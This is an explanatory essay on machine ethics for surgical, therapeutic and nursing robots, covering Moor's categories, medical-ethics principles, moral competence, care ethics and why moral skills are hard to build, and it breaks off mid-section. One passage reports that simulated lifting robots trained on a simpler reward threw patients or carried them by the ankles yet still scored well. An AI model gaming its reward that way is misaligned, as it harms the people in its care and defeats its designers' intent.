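# Why it is hard to build morally competent medical robots, and whether partial moral skill makes people uneasy

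## What do medical robots do, and why would they need morality?

Medical robots work in surgery, therapy or nursing care. Some cut and drill under a surgeon's control, others lead exercises and memory games, and others carry medicines, prompt people to eat or lift them out of bed. A chatbot without a body is not a medical robot, though its software may run inside one. Machine ethics is the study of how machines could make moral decisions, not of the ethics of the people who build and use them. It matters for medical robots because a patient's wishes, welfare, dignity and safety can conflict, sometimes when no doctor, nurse or relative is in the room.

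A woman with dementia might get up at three in the morning, dress and walk to the front door because she believes she is late for a job she left years ago. Her daughter is asleep upstairs, and a small wheeled robot with a camera and a speaker is in the hall. The robot could tell her that it is night, ask about the job and steer the conversation towards a cup of tea, wake the daughter, or stay silent and let her go. Its list of daily reminders covers breakfast and tablets, but not what to do in this situation.

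The woman is invented, but carers describe nights much like this one. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, interviewed 14 family carers and professionals, eight of whom called disorientation a particular problem at night. One professional carer suggested that a robot could say it is dark outside and not yet time to get up. The same carer said that when people handle these situations, "sometimes we tell the truth, sometimes we don't, to reduce stress". Others reported that correcting people leaves them angry or overwhelmed. Ten of the 14 wanted the robot to bring in a carer for some episodes, such as those involving danger or uncertainty, but one mental health practitioner thought it would be much better if the robot got the person back to bed without disturbing the carer. Nobody in the study had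 tried such a robot, so these are opinions about an imagined one, but they suggest that experienced carers have no single rule to give an engineer.

### Surgical, therapeutic and nursing robots

The division into three kinds comes from Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist in Switzerland. *Surgical, Therapeutic, Nursing and Sex Robots in Machine and Information Ethics* (Bendel, 2015) included sex robots as a fourth kind, but he dropped them from a later overview because they matter little in healthcare.

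Surgical robots make very short, precise cuts, and mill and drill bone. A physician normally controls them, beside the table or from another place, though they may work more or less alone within narrow limits of time and space. The da Vinci system, which Bendel described as popular in clinics for removing the prostate or the womb, is a telerobot, meaning it carries out its operator's movements. A newer machine in Beijing works similarly and assists in percutaneous coronary intervention, in which doctors open narrowed heart arteries from inside the vessel. According to People's Daily's *Medical robots facilitate Beijing Anzhen Hospital's smart transformation*, the lead surgeon steers the arm with joysticks and push rods from an adjacent control room, while nurses and assistants stay with the patient. Although the robot reaches into the patient's body, its autonomy (the degree to which it acts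 without a person directing each step) is very low, and a surgeon is there to deal with anything morally difficult that comes up. For this reason, Bendel's later overview, *The Spy who Loved and Nursed Me*, published by Heise, leaves out surgical robots and covers only machines that are more or less autonomous.

Therapeutic robots support a treatment or carry it out. Some physically support the patient. In *Robôs cuidadores*, Chen describes exoskeletons in Chinese rehabilitation centres that support older people's hips and knees and adapt to the way each person walks. Others work mainly through talk and play. CBS News reported in *Bay Area adult day care center uses AI-powered robot to entertain clients* that a four-foot robot called Mirokai plays music and leads trivia games at a day centre in San Jose, where most of its audience has mild to moderate dementia. A research robot has also led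 cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of mental exercises for people with dementia, in nine patients' homes for a week. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) report in *Co-STAR* that the patients completed nearly half of the daily sessions, more than is typical when a carer leads them. The sessions ran without a therapist, but relatives often helped to start them.

Nursing robots are the most varied group, and many of those now in use carry supplies or move equipment. In Taiwan, a robot called Nurabot brings wound-care kits and health leaflets to the bedside. After a trial on one ward in Taichung, it is entering more hospitals, according to *AI機器人護理師走入病房 掀醫療革命* on the news site 聯合新聞網. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes a machine launched in September 2026 that moves only empty hospital beds.

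A robot in a private home interacts more with the patient. The Los Angeles Times article *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) describes a university pilot in New Hampshire, where a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 looks after Brian Marquis, who has a brain injury and dementia. The robot asks him whether he wants to exercise, tells him to answer yes or no, and plays a workout video if he agrees. His care protocol covers meals, medicines, the evening routine, and washing prompts that come only after he has gone into the bathroom. His wife can now leave him with the robot while she buys groceries.

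So far, few medical robots have combined close bodily contact with high autonomy. The surgical robot works deep inside the body but under constant direction, while the porter robot finds its own way along a corridor but touches nobody. Chen also describes an exception, nursing robots in China that automatically detect waste, clean a bedridden resident and dry the skin. Engineers are trying to combine contact and autonomy further. In *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot called AIREC lifted a medical mannequin out of bed, carried it to a wheelchair and set it down without human intervention. The mannequin weighed 15 kilograms, and the robot can carry about 35, far less than most adults weigh. AIREC also replayed movements computed beforehand in simulation, so it could not have adjusted its grip if a patient had flinched. This was a laboratory demonstration,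 but with a real patient the same task would involve a robot holding a frail person in its arms with nobody else controlling it.

### When does a machine count as ethical?

A robot can help or harm patients without having any morality. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor called the lowest of the four kinds ethical impact agents. Their actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time.

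The next category is implicit ethical agents, whose designers have built ethical considerations, usually about safety, into the way they work. Moor's examples include cash machines that pay out the right amount and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. AIREC is an example from care. Miller and colleagues compared their training method with a simpler version that rewarded the robot only for reducing the distance between the body and the wheelchair. In simulation, the simpler version mostly produced robots that threw the patient, lifted them by the head or carried them upside down by the ankles. The robots still earned reward because nothing in the scoring ruled this out. The full method rewards progress only while the robot stays close to the body, and the engineers chose the points of contact to make the transfer more comfortable. These choices reflect the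 engineers' concern for the patient, but the robot itself has no concept of comfort or dignity.

Moor defines an explicit ethical agent as one that can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. It acts from ethical principles, whereas an implicit agent only acts in line with them. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality (their thoughts are about something) and free will, and normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor thought machine ethics could make progress without settling whether a robot will ever be a full ethical agent. He recommended aiming for explicit agents and considered implicit agents too modest a goal.

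The border between implicit and explicit ethics is less firm than the labels suggest. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) granted that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree. This can make it hard to classify what Bendel calls a simple moral machine, one that follows a few fixed moral rules in a narrow task. Stretch 4's washing prompts are an example. A robot that told Marquis in front of visitors to wash would embarrass him, and the bathroom rule prevents this whether or not its programmers were thinking of his dignity. Whether that rule counts as implicit or explicit ethics is partly a matter of taste, but either way it will not help with the woman at the front door.

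Moral competence would help. It is the capacity to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it, act on it and explain the act. Moral skills are the separate abilities that make it up. One acceptable answer does not prove competence, because a robot that always says "it is night" will sometimes calm the person who hears it. Moor proposed testing robots in one area of decision at a time, by asking for their justifications and comparing these with the justifications of good human decision-makers. He added a restriction that fits nursing care well, which is that a person could rightly insist on choosing her own next meal even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose it.

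### The four principles of medical ethics

A standard account describes what a medical robot would have to notice and weigh. The American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that four principles are central to biomedicine, and *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* briefly states each one.

Respect for patient autonomy protects a patient's right to decide about their own treatment. A patient who understands what her evening tablet is for may refuse it, and the nurse must respect her decision even if it seems foolish. The principle also obliges carers to disclose information, check that the patient has understood it and make sure the choice is voluntary. A robot can accept "no" to its exercise prompt without meeting any of these obligations, and they are the harder part of respecting autonomy when the patient has dementia.

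Beneficence is the duty to do good and to prevent or remove harm. Moving a bedridden man into a chair helps protect him from pressure injuries, so there is a reason to do it even when he finds it tiring. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm, and it requires stopping the lift if the grip is hurting his shoulder. It can also rule out an intervention altogether. According to *Ethical considerations in surgical care*, weighing benefits against risks sometimes shows that the best care is no treatment.

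Justice concerns fairness between patients. People often discuss it as a question of budgets, but *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* notes that it can also be a question of whether one practitioner treats all their patients equally. Suppose two patients ring at once on a ward with a single robot. If the robot always goes to the nearer bed, it saves time, but the patient in the farther bed always has to wait.

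The principles identify what is at stake but don't rank it. They sometimes conflict, and *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* says that deciding what to do then takes careful balancing. For the woman at the front door, beneficence and non-maleficence are reasons not to let her walk out into the cold, and non-maleficence is also a reason not to frighten her with a blunt correction. Respect for patient autonomy protects her autonomous preferences, but a robot would have to determine whether her wish to reach a job that no longer exists is one of them before it could apply the principle.

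### Bendel's argument of 2015

Bendel approached the same difficulty by collecting questions about each kind of robot. He asked what the machine should do and, separately, what its use means for the people around it. The table lists some of these questions.

| Kind of robot | What should the machine do? | What about the people around it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical | Should it have moral skills, and which? Should it only follow duties, or also estimate consequences? May it refuse to operate? Must it voice concerns and report unforeseen events? | Who is responsible for poor surgery? Does the robot disturb communication in the operating team? What if only some clinics can afford one? |
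| Therapeutic | What should it do when several drugs are suitable, or several patients need therapy? What if patients come to depend on it? Should it make clear that it is only a machine? | How should people handle the personal data it collects and evaluates? Does it reduce contact between patients? |
| Nursing | The same questions as for the other kinds | Should patients be able to rule out future robot care in an advance directive? |

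From the sheer number of questions Bendel concluded that complexity seems to be the main challenge in building moral medical machines. What follows takes him only a few lines, and it comes apart into four steps:

1. A robot with moral skills raises an expectation. People will expect it to make correct decisions, and to make them flexibly.
2. Medicine puts that expectation to work in very different situations and on very different levels.
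3. A simple moral machine has only a few fixed rules for a narrow task, so it will disappoint the expectation.
4. The disappointment may cause the uncanny valley effect, or enhance it. The uncanny valley is the dip in liking, and the rise in eeriness, that researchers report for things that look or act almost but not quite human.

Bendel does not state the third step outright but implies it with the word "therefore". He does not object to simple moral machines as such, and calls them "in many cases the right choice". This makes the argument awkward for designers, because the simple machines he would often recommend may unsettle patients.

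The number of questions about medical robots is weaker evidence of complexity than it seems. Bendel lists 28 questions for surgical and therapeutic robots, but 13 are about liability, cost, data and other matters that people have to settle among themselves, and two of the others appear in both lists with almost identical wording. He acknowledges the overlap and adds that some solutions could probably carry over from one type of robot to another. Better evidence is that some questions have no single answer that suits everyone, such as whether a therapeutic robot should tell patients that it is only a machine. Bendel observes that a robot that keeps saying so is transparent and honest, but may also cause uncertainty and frustration.

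Step 1 is a claim about psychology, and designers can respond by not raising the expectation, as the makers of Stretch 4 chose to do. Their chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, told the Associated Press, in an article that the Los Angeles Times ran, that a robot that looks like a humanoid sets expectations so high that it will struggle to meet them. Momotaz Begum, who runs the New Hampshire pilot, said in the same article that her team had learned that "the look doesn't matter". Both were talking about appearance, but Bendel claims that moral skills raise expectations too, and a plain body might not prevent that.

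He hedges step 4 with "might" and cites no experiment, survey or other data to support it. Shortly afterwards he writes that the field needs more theory and data, and that researchers will have to interview patients and professional staff.

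## Which moral skills would such a robot need?

Bendel asked which moral skills a medical robot should have and left the question open. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, gave a detailed answer. They began by asking what makes people morally competent and how engineers might give a machine the same capacities.

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) named four components of moral competence: a system of norms with the language and concepts for talking about them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. Later, in *Learning How to Behave*, they listed five: moral norms and a moral vocabulary, which a robot has to possess, and moral judgement, moral action and moral communication, which it has to carry out. Most of the change is regrouping, but the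 headings no longer include affect (feeling), which bears on whether a machine that feels nothing can be morally competent.

Malle describes a case that tests every component. A cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine, and the supervising doctor is not available to approve it. Malle raised the case in an interview with Brown University (2014) and again in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), where he left it unanswered. He gives no further detail, so suppose the patient is a man with cancer in his spine and it is two in the morning. His prescription allows a dose every four hours, and he had the last one at midnight. The robot can open the medicine drawer, and the doctor is not answering the phone.

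### Norms and the words for them

Several norms apply to the man's request. A nurse must not give morphine beyond the prescription without a doctor's approval. A nurse should also relieve pain, take an adult's account of his own pain seriously, and not walk away from someone in distress. To apply these norms, the robot has to recognise that the man is the patient on the chart and that he is asking for a controlled drug too early. It also has to know how strict each norm is, since the rule about approval matters far more than the one about keeping the ward quiet at night.

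Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, proposed that the human norm system has four properties, and the robot nurse would need them all. It must be able to learn norms flexibly. Its norms must be structured, because the approval rule has exceptions and is related to the duty to relieve pain. It must activate the right norms for the context, because a plea for "more" means something else when the man is holding out an empty cup. It must also keep its norms up to date, because a specialist may have changed the man's prescription that afternoon.

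The fourth property is flexible learning, and the morphine rule is a hard case for it. Malle explained for Robohub that people learn many norms by noticing what usually happens and how others react when someone departs from it. This does not work when the regularity is that nobody does a certain thing. A robot could watch a ward for a year without seeing anyone give unapproved morphine and still not know whether this was strictly prohibited or had simply never come up, so someone would have to tell it. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) also found no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms, so engineers had no finished design to copy from psychology.

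A robot with only the approval rule would refuse and leave the man in pain until four. If it had only the duty to relieve pain, it would open the drawer, which could be dangerous because too much morphine can stop a person's breathing.

The robot also needs words and concepts for talking about norms and breaches of them. If the man says "you can't leave me like this", it must recognize an accusation rather than a remark about where he is. When it refuses a request, it must give the specific reason, because he could respond differently to each one. The drawer may be jammed, the robot may lack permission, or it may have permission but judge the dose unsafe. If permission is the only problem, for instance, he could ask for another doctor. A stock phrase such as "this request could not be completed" would not tell him the reason. Language models can now easily produce better sentences than that,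 but this doesn't establish whether they pass tests of moral competence.

### Judging, acting and explaining

Moral judgement means evaluating conduct against the norms. The robot might have to judge whether the doctor is neglecting his patient or resuscitating someone else, which affects what it should report in the morning but not what the man needs now. The urgent judgement is whether making him wait until four would be wrong, which depends on what he is going through. The cancer may have broken a vertebra, or he may be frightened and want company, or confused about where he is. Malle holds that robots need a theory of mind for such situations, the ability to infer what other people feel, want and believe.

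The robot must also judge from his breathing, his alertness and his earlier doses whether another would be safe. Its sensors could give false readings. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, points out that pulse oximeters, which were validated mainly on lighter skin, overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. A robot that trusted the reading could wrongly conclude that a dark-skinned man had enough oxygen for more morphine. Even with accurate readings, the robot could mistake begging for a sign of addiction, or silence at three o'clock for relief when he has only given up asking.

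Once it has judged the situation, the robot can do more than agree or refuse to give the drug. It can ring a second doctor, fetch a human nurse from the next ward, check the chart for an extra dose prescribed for sudden pain, help the man into a better position, or stay with him. In this version of the case, it should not open the drawer on its own authority. Another half hour of severe pain is bad, but a fatal overdose is irreversible, and the robot can still call other people. If the man were days from death and his doctor had already written that comfort came first, the balance might be different, although a careful doctor would have prescribed the extra dose in advance.

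Malle suggests that norms could enter a robot's planning as constraints on its actions. A constraint would stop the robot from opening the drawer, but it would not make the robot look for a second doctor when the first doesn't answer. The robot could therefore judge correctly that the man needs help tonight and still keep calling the same doctor.

Both the patient and the doctor need an explanation. The patient needs to hear that the robot is not allowed to give him more without approval, whom it is calling, and that it will stay with him. The doctor it eventually reaches needs the times of the doses, the breathing rate and a description of the pain, all within a few seconds. The robot might say whatever calms the patient fastest. Telling him that the doctor is on the way would calm him for ten minutes, but if nobody came, he would have little reason to believe what it said next.

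Malle and Scheutz's account of moral communication includes explaining one's own violations afterwards, which can mean justifying them, apologising or promising to do better. If the man waited two hours because the robot had an old phone number, someone should tell him so, even if it is doubtful that a robot can answer for its acts. They judged that the robots of the time had "at best rudimentary moral competence".

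### What care ethics adds

Malle's case begins when the man begs, but a good nurse might have noticed earlier, at one o'clock, that he had put down his book and was lying very stiffly. Care ethics, which starts from people's dependence on one another rather than from universal rules, counts this noticing as part of morality. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into phases, and Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) set out the moral quality that belongs to each in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*.

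The first phase is "caring about", which takes attentiveness. The second is "taking care of", in which someone accepts the need as theirs to deal with. Tronto calls this quality responsibility and distinguishes it from following rules set in advance. A robot that has rung the doctor and logged the call may have done everything its rules require without anyone having taken responsibility for the man's pain.

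Caregiving, the hands-on work, takes competence. Tronto treats competence as a moral matter and would not let carers excuse incompetence by pointing to a professional code. If the man lay in pain because the robot overlooked an extra dose on his chart, having followed the protocol for unanswered calls would not excuse the robot. In the fourth phase, care receiving, the carer finds out how the person has responded. The robot would ask him again after twenty minutes and try something else if the new position had not helped.

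Tronto later added "caring with," which depends on trust and solidarity among citizens who all need care at some time. At this level, the main issue is that the hospital left the robot alone at night with a man in severe pain and one doctor to call. No amount of moral skill in the robot would make that a good arrangement.

None of this settles whether to open the drawer. Tronto accepts that care involves conflict, and that telling carers to be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive will not resolve it. Pirni and colleagues want to add two guiding principles to her account, autonomy and vulnerability, partly because a programmer needs something more definite to work from. But the two principles still conflict here, because the man wants the drug and is also vulnerable to it.

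Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, argues in his chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015) that good care lies in how people do things. He separates know-that, the theory in textbooks, from know-how, the practical skill that comes from working with patients. Beginners rely on rules, while experienced nurses grasp a situation more directly. He compares care to cooking for a friend, where the concern is part of the cooking itself. The cook can use a microwave and still show concern, as long as they don't do it carelessly.

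Two nurses could refuse the man in the same words and raise his bed to the same angle, but one might keep her eyes on the chart while the other sits down, lets him finish speaking and moves him slowly because she has felt him tense. Coeckelbergh considers this difference ethical as well as technical, because he doesn't see "doing ethics" as an activity separate from nursing. His view poses a problem for engineers who want to finish the robot first and add morality later.

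In 2015, Coeckelbergh thought machines were improving at know-that (factual knowledge) but doubted they could acquire the full practical and ethical skill of a human expert. Robots have since learned more by practice. The lifting robot AIREC, for example, learned in simulation, although on bodies that could not feel a clumsy grip. Coeckelbergh also thinks human care is not always warm. Hospitals had become bureaucratic long before robots arrived, he writes, and doctors and nurses "started to act like robots". He welcomes machines that help people to care well.

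### Is good behaviour enough without concern?

Kimani is more sceptical. After working through Tronto's phases, she concludes that the competence of robots is "operational rather than moral". In an example close to the morphine case, a dispensing system can deliver the right drug at the right dose, but it cannot tell whether the patient is well enough to take it at that moment or seems more confused than yesterday. She doubts that better sensors would solve this. A system that measured pupils and detected distress would still only recognise patterns within the limits of its training. It would have no motive to relieve suffering and, unlike a nurse, could not be affected by the patient's distress.

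Her paper is a conceptual analysis with no original data, and it combines claims that need different kinds of support. Whether machines can handle unfamiliar situations is an empirical question, and better machines could change the answer. For example, a robot could recognize that a symptom is new and fetch a nurse without understanding the symptom. But even a perfect record of patient care would not prove that anything motivates a machine to help.

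The patient may not need it to. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) discusses a distinction that supports this reply. The machine ethicists Susan and Michael Anderson separate moral responsibility, which requires intentionality and free will, from performing the morally correct action. A robot could act correctly without being morally responsible. Coeckelbergh also argued in earlier work that people have no direct access to one another's inner states, so moral life already depends on how others appear. Kimani replies that this argument shows how easily a simulation can pass for the real thing, not that robots are moral agents.

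But a patient cannot inspect a human nurse's motives either. Even a kind nurse may be short with him in the twelfth hour of her shift, while a robot does not get tired or angry. If the robot notices his pain, finds a doctor, tells him the truth and stays with him, it is hard to say what he has lacked.

Concern matters when nobody has specified good behaviour in advance. A nurse who cares about the man keeps investigating his pain after she finishes the checklist, and she may find that the new pain comes from a blocked catheter rather than the cancer. A robot without concern would need something else to make it keep looking. Engineers might be able to supply that, but they would have to show that it works in cases they had not prepared for.

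Patients may also care about who or what comforts them. Kimani reports that people rate machine-written replies as highly empathetic but trust them less after learning that a machine wrote them. The study she cites compared a chatbot's answers with doctors' answers on a public forum, so it is weak evidence about a robot at a bedside.

Sharkey objects to calling robots "moral" or "ethical" too readily, since the behaviour often has more to do with safety. A drawer that stays locked until four, for example, is a useful safety feature. A robot that noticed, weighed, acted and explained well through many different nights would deserve to be called moral, whether or not it felt anything, but that would not show that it cared about the man. Someone who sees a nurse every hour might not mind if it didn't, but someone whose main company is the robot has more to lose.

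### How much does each kind of robot need?

Malle expected the robots of the near future to work in specific roles and limited settings, which reduces the number of norms each one has to learn. A robot in a home for older people does not need to know how to behave in a kindergarten. The reduction is smaller in nursing, because a single shift can include medicines, washing, a family quarrel and a death. Surgical robots need the fewest moral skills, though they would need more if they became more autonomous. Nobody has measured these needs, so the levels in the table are estimates based on what each kind of robot does now.

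| Skill | Surgical robot | Therapeutic robot | Nursing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Low: the surgeon applies the rules, and the robot mainly needs safety limits | Medium: sessions follow a programme, but patients may refuse, stop or want privacy | High: medicines, washing, meals and visitors all bring their own norms |
| Moral vocabulary | Low: it mostly gives technical warnings to trained staff | Medium: patients object to exercises and ask what kind of thing it is | High: patients plead, accuse and ask for promises |
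| Moral judgement | Low: the surgeon judges whether to continue | Medium: it must tell exhaustion from reluctance before it encourages anyone | High: it must tell pain from fear or confusion, sometimes with nobody else there |
| Moral decision and action | Low: it carries out the surgeon's movements and must stop on command | Medium: it mostly chooses whether to continue, change or end an exercise | High: giving or withholding a drug, or lifting someone badly, can do harm at once |
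| Moral communication | Medium: the team needs prompt and clear reports of anything unforeseen | High: much of the treatment is talk, so pressure or deceit would damage it | High: it must explain refusals to patients and hand problems over to staff |
| Attentiveness and responsiveness | Low: the operating team watches the patient | High: Kimani criticises the robots Paro and Pepper for comforting everyone alike, whatever the reason for their distress | High: many needs go unspoken, and help that worked yesterday may fail today |
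| Know-how in manner | Medium: precision matters greatly, but the surgeon and team provide the reassurance | High: tone and pace affect whether a patient carries on | High: washing or lifting can humiliate a patient even when the robot completes the task |

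## Why are these skills hard to build into a machine?

A nursing robot needs almost every moral skill at a high level, and engineers face five separate difficulties in building these skills. The robot has to work out which facts matter, judge a patient's state from unclear signs, and act when principles conflict. People also disagree about what it should do, and there may be far too many situations and plans to compute. Solving one difficulty often leaves the others unsolved. For example, a faster computer could compare more plans but would not settle a disagreement between a patient and his daughter.

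### Which facts matter?

A robot brings a woman on a hospital ward her breakfast and plays the cheerful music she asked for the day before. The patient in the next bed died during the night. The robot detects the empty space but uses this only to plan a wider turn with the trolley. Most nurses would realise that the death matters and leave the music off. An engineer could add "recent death nearby" to the facts the robot checks, but a different fact might matter the next day, such as that the woman is waiting for a biopsy result or that it is her late son's birthday.

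Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. The machine first identifies the morally relevant factors of each option and uses them to compare the options. It then classifies the options as permissible, forbidden or obligatory, and finally selects one and carries it out. A mistake in identifying the factors can go unnoticed in the later stages. If the robot never considers the death, it will classify the music as permissible, even if all its later reasoning is sound.

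The philosopher John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that nobody could write a complete set of rules for living well, a claim philosophers call the uncodifiability of ethics. If a thoughtful person tried to put everything she knew about good behaviour into a code, she would eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind about anything. In McDowell's account, a good person sees what a situation calls for without having to deduce it from a rule.

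Jonathan Dancy goes further and argues that moral thought does not depend on general principles at all, a position called particularism. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. On the ward, the death is a reason to turn off the music, but it could be a reason to leave it on if the woman finds the silence frightening. A complete list of relevant facts would therefore not be enough, because the robot would also need to know how each one counted in that case.

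Yet hospitals use general rules every day, and many of them work. Professional codes cover harm, privacy and informed consent without describing each patient. In the preface to their collection on machine medical ethics, van Rysewyk and Pontier describe Tatjana Kochetkova's proposal to limit machines to "consensus cases", for which professional codes already exist. Particularism does not rule this out. A reason that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another, but such reversals may be rare, and a robot that only delivers medicines might never encounter one.

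The reply is less convincing for a companion robot, because it spends whole days with a person and meets many situations that no code covers. Codes also depend on the judgement of the people who read them. "Respect the patient's dignity" can guide a nurse who has noticed the empty bed, but it will not make a robot notice it. Pirni and colleagues give a cruder example of a lack of judgement, in which a care robot programmed to promote a patient's good might try to stop the surgeon who is about to operate.

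### What is the patient feeling?

A robot that knew which facts to check would still have to find out which were true. It cannot observe pain, fear or consent directly. A man who grimaces as he stands up may be in pain or just making an effort. A woman who nods at everything the robot proposes may agree, may not have heard, or may be nodding to end the conversation.

Mental capacity, the ability to make a particular decision, is even harder to assess. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have it. Anyone who doubts that a person has capacity must consider whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. A woman might be able to choose her lunch but not decide about an operation, and her capacity to make the same decision might change during the day. A robot could check her memory by asking her to repeat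 what it had told her, but her answer would show little about whether she had weighed the information.

More accurate sensors would help less than one might expect. Suppose that a robot checks patients for pain 1,000 times, and that they are in pain 50 of those times. If its software recognises 90 per cent of the cases of pain and correctly clears 90 per cent of the others, it will find 45 cases of pain and raise 95 false alarms, so about two alarms in three will be false. A less sensitive setting would spare patients needless questions but leave more of them in pain, so the engineer who chooses the setting makes a moral decision, perhaps without realising it.

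The robot doesn't have to be certain, though, because it can ask. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) describes a mathematical framework that suits this approach, the partially observable Markov decision process. The machine assigns a probability to each state the world might be in, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and picks the action with the best expected result. Asking a question counts as an action, valued partly for what the answer would reveal. A robot that put the chance of pain at one in three might therefore ask the man about his hip before helping him further.

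Asking patients about their pain works least well with those who most need somebody to notice it, such as patients who can no longer speak or who always say they are fine. For them, the robot would have to know what pain looks like in each person. Some people seem to want this from a robot. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) surveyed 271 people in Sweden, most of them aged 25 or under, about an imagined robot in one of six jobs. One participant, asked to imagine a surgical robot, did not care whether it could feel pain but wanted it to understand that pain affects individuals differently and to consider how much a procedure would hurt the patient afterwards.

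### Which principle should win?

A man with poor balance who fell last week asks the robot that walks beside him to wait outside the bathroom. The robot has to weigh his privacy and autonomy against the danger of another fall.

Any fixed ranking of safety and his wishes would settle the matter but soon lead to bad results. A robot that always put safety first would follow him in every time and might eventually try to keep him in his chair, while one that always put his wishes first would leave him on the floor with a broken hip because he had told it not to call anyone.

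An engineer could add an exception for serious injuries, then another for confused patients. Pirni and colleagues doubt that the list of exceptions would ever be complete. The more rules a machine has, the more likely some of them are to conflict. Four principles form six pairs that could conflict, and 20 rules form 190 pairs. Any criteria for overriding a rule will probably create new dilemmas.

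An engineer who replaced all the rules with one principle, such as maximising wellbeing, would still have to decide whether wellbeing meant a longer life, more pleasure or the satisfaction of the patient's preferences. The engineer would also have to decide how far ahead the robot should look and whose wellbeing counted. Pirni and colleagues imagine a fire at the home of a patient who has guests. They think that, morally, the robot should consider everyone, but people might not want a care robot that did not put its owner first.

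Nurses have no agreed ranking either, but they still help people use the bathroom safely, often by finding an option that satisfies both principles well enough. Some conflicts exist mainly because the designer gave the machine too few options. Here, the robot could wait outside with the door ajar, ask the man to call out when he has finished, and go in if it hears him fall.

The order of the principles could also depend on the patient's condition. In another chapter of the collection by van Rysewyk and Pontier, Johan Hoorn imagines a robot caring for someone with advanced dementia and asks whether it should obey every command. He proposes a seven-step test of responsibility that gives the principles of medical ethics different priorities. Other researchers have built systems that score duties in each case. Someone still has to supply the priorities or scores for all these methods, and people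 disagree about them.

### Whose answer is right?

A chess program can learn from past games because everyone agrees who won, but engineers have no comparable record of moral decisions in care because people disagree about which ones were right. In some families, relatives expect to hear a terminal diagnosis first and to decide how much the patient should know, but many doctors would consider it wrong to tell anyone before the patient. A robot trained on one group's answers would give answers that the other considers wrong.

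Members of the public see the problem too. Of the comments Nääs and colleagues analysed from 84 of their participants, 16 raised concerns about robots and morality. One participant wrote that a surgical robot's morality would depend on its programmer's opinions, and asked, "And who says that person is right?" The participants had similar cultural backgrounds, yet some still doubted that a programmer could speak for them.

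One could ask many people and combine their answers, but the result can depend on how one combines them. Suppose a care home resident with diabetes asks the robot for a second slice of cake. The robot could bring it, offer fruit instead or refuse. Nine people rank the options as follows.

| Who | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four residents | Bring the cake | Offer fruit | Refuse |
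| Three relatives | Refuse | Offer fruit | Bring the cake |
| Two nurses | Offer fruit | Refuse | Bring the cake |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the robot brings the cake, by four votes to three and two. If fruit, the least popular first choice, drops out and the nurses' votes pass to their second choice, the robot refuses, by five votes to four. If people vote on the options two at a time, fruit wins, because it beats cake by five to four and refusal by six to three. All three procedures are reasonable, but they produce different results from the same preferences.

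This vote is invented, but it illustrates Baum and Slavkovik's argument that aggregation is "not a morally neutral technical step", because someone has to decide who takes part, how to find out what they think and which procedure to use. Moor would object to the vote itself, since he thinks a person can rightly insist on choosing her own next meal. If he is right, only the resident's view should decide. But limiting the vote to one person is also a moral choice that the designer has to defend.

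Even when people disagree about what a robot should do, engineers can test for failures that almost everyone condemns. The residents, relatives and nurses would probably all reject a robot that mocked the man for asking or told him falsely that the cake had run out. For the choice between cake, fruit and refusal, engineers can record the resident's own preference and state openly whose view the robot follows when people differ. Some questions remain contested, but the people affected can at least see what the designers decided and object to it.

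### How much would the robot have to compute?

Suppose an engineer describes every situation with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is awake, alone or in pain. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so 20 features give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. An expert who judged one situation a minute for eight hours a day would need 2,185 working days, or almost nine years with weekends and holidays off.

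This figure overstates the problem if the features combine in a regular way. If each one always shifts the decision in the same direction by the same amount, the engineer needs only 20 weights, and the robot adds them up. Letting every pair of features interact would add 190 numbers, which is still manageable. Many combinations also never occur. For example, a patient cannot ask for water while fast asleep.

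If the features combine irregularly, as Dancy's view suggests they might, the figure understates the problem. Knowing the right answer for one combination would not help with the next, so every situation would need its own judgement. The 20 features also omit anything the engineer did not think of, and they describe only a single moment, while the robot must also decide what to do over the next hour.

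Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, studied how the computation needed to solve moral problems grows as the problems get larger. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as its square or cube. If the number of steps doubles with each added item, the problem is intractable. A faster computer does each step in less time but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

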